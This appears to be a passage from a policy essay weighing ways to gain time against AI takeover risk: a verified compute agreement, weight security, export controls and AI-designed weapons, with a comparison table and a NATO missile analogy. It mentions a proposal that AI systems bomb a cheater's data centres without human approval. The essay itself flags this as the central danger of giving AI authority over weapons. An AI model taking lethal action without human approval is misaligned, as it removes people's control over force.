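Forethought worries more about what happens if the agreement breaks down. Plan A pauses software progress but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 (365 days ÷ 5²) and 14 hours in 2040 (365 days ÷ 5⁴), so someone who broke the agreement might complete one before anyone else noticed.

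Countries might also decide not to enforce the agreement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would probably lose its own, so it might prefer to race. The fear of retaliation, which discourages nuclear attacks, would here discourage the attack that the agreement relies on. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval. That would give AI authority over weapons, which is also the central danger of the weapons strategy.

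Forethought's other suggestion is to freeze computing power and let software advance slowly. AI progress would then speed up less sharply if the agreement broke down, though software is easier to copy in secret and the resulting models might be harder to understand. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

The table compares the main ways to gain time. The figures for security and export controls come from the illustrative examples above.

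| Source of time | Time it might gain | How soon it could work | What it needs from rivals | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed weapons and missile defences | Possibly years if the rival gives in, otherwise little or none | Months for simple defences, two to five years for Pimpale's first-strike force | They neither attack first nor catch up, and they obey demands to stop | The weapons arrive too late, provoke a war or fall under AI control |
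| Protecting model weights | One or two months on average, up to seven if it prevents a theft | Weeks for basic measures, years against the best spies | Nothing | Insiders, leaked research and distillation |
| Export controls on chips | About 2 to 14 months | A year or more for the full effect | Nothing, though other chip-making countries must cooperate | Smuggling, Chinese chips, lobbying and retaliation |
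| Verified agreement (Plan A) | About ten years, with a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening | Once both sides have a deal and the equipment to check it | Consent, inspections and data centres they leave open to attack | No deal, hidden cheating or a collapse after computing has grown |

Security and export controls can start now without anyone's consent, but they gain months rather than the years that many researchers think safety work needs. An agreement or the weapons strategy could gain more time, but both depend on what the rival decides.

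### Can weapons and agreements support each other?

A supporter of the weapons strategy could argue that rivals negotiate seriously only when they have something to fear. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A government that had refused to discuss its AI programme might likewise reconsider when it saw new interceptors being deployed.

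Weapons could also help an agreement last. Someone has to be able to punish cheating, and Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres. AI-designed sensors might find hidden data centres. A leader with some missile defence might accept an agreement it could not verify perfectly, because it would be less exposed if the rival cheated.

The opposing case is that secret weapons research destroys the trust an agreement needs. Inspectors cannot confirm that a country has stopped dangerous AI work if its most advanced systems are designing weapons in laboratories they are not allowed to enter. Any exemption for military research would be the obvious way to cheat. A rival would also doubt that a government secretly seeking a military advantage meant to slow AI development.

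In the NATO example, however, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived, in the same month as the Able Archer scare. Agreement came eight years after the original decision, which would be too late for a leader with a seven-month lead.

Like MAIM, Plan A needs data centres that a rival can destroy, but the weapons strategy would defend them. A leader that had already built the defences would have to give them up, or move its computing to places they did not cover, before its rival could rely on the agreement.

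Capped defences that a rival can count might therefore coexist with a deal, but a secret programme to find the rival's submarines probably could not. A leader could propose talks before starting such a programme and turn to weapons if the talks failed. This would delay the weapons by some months, but weapons that take at least two years to field would come too late for a seven-month lead anyway.
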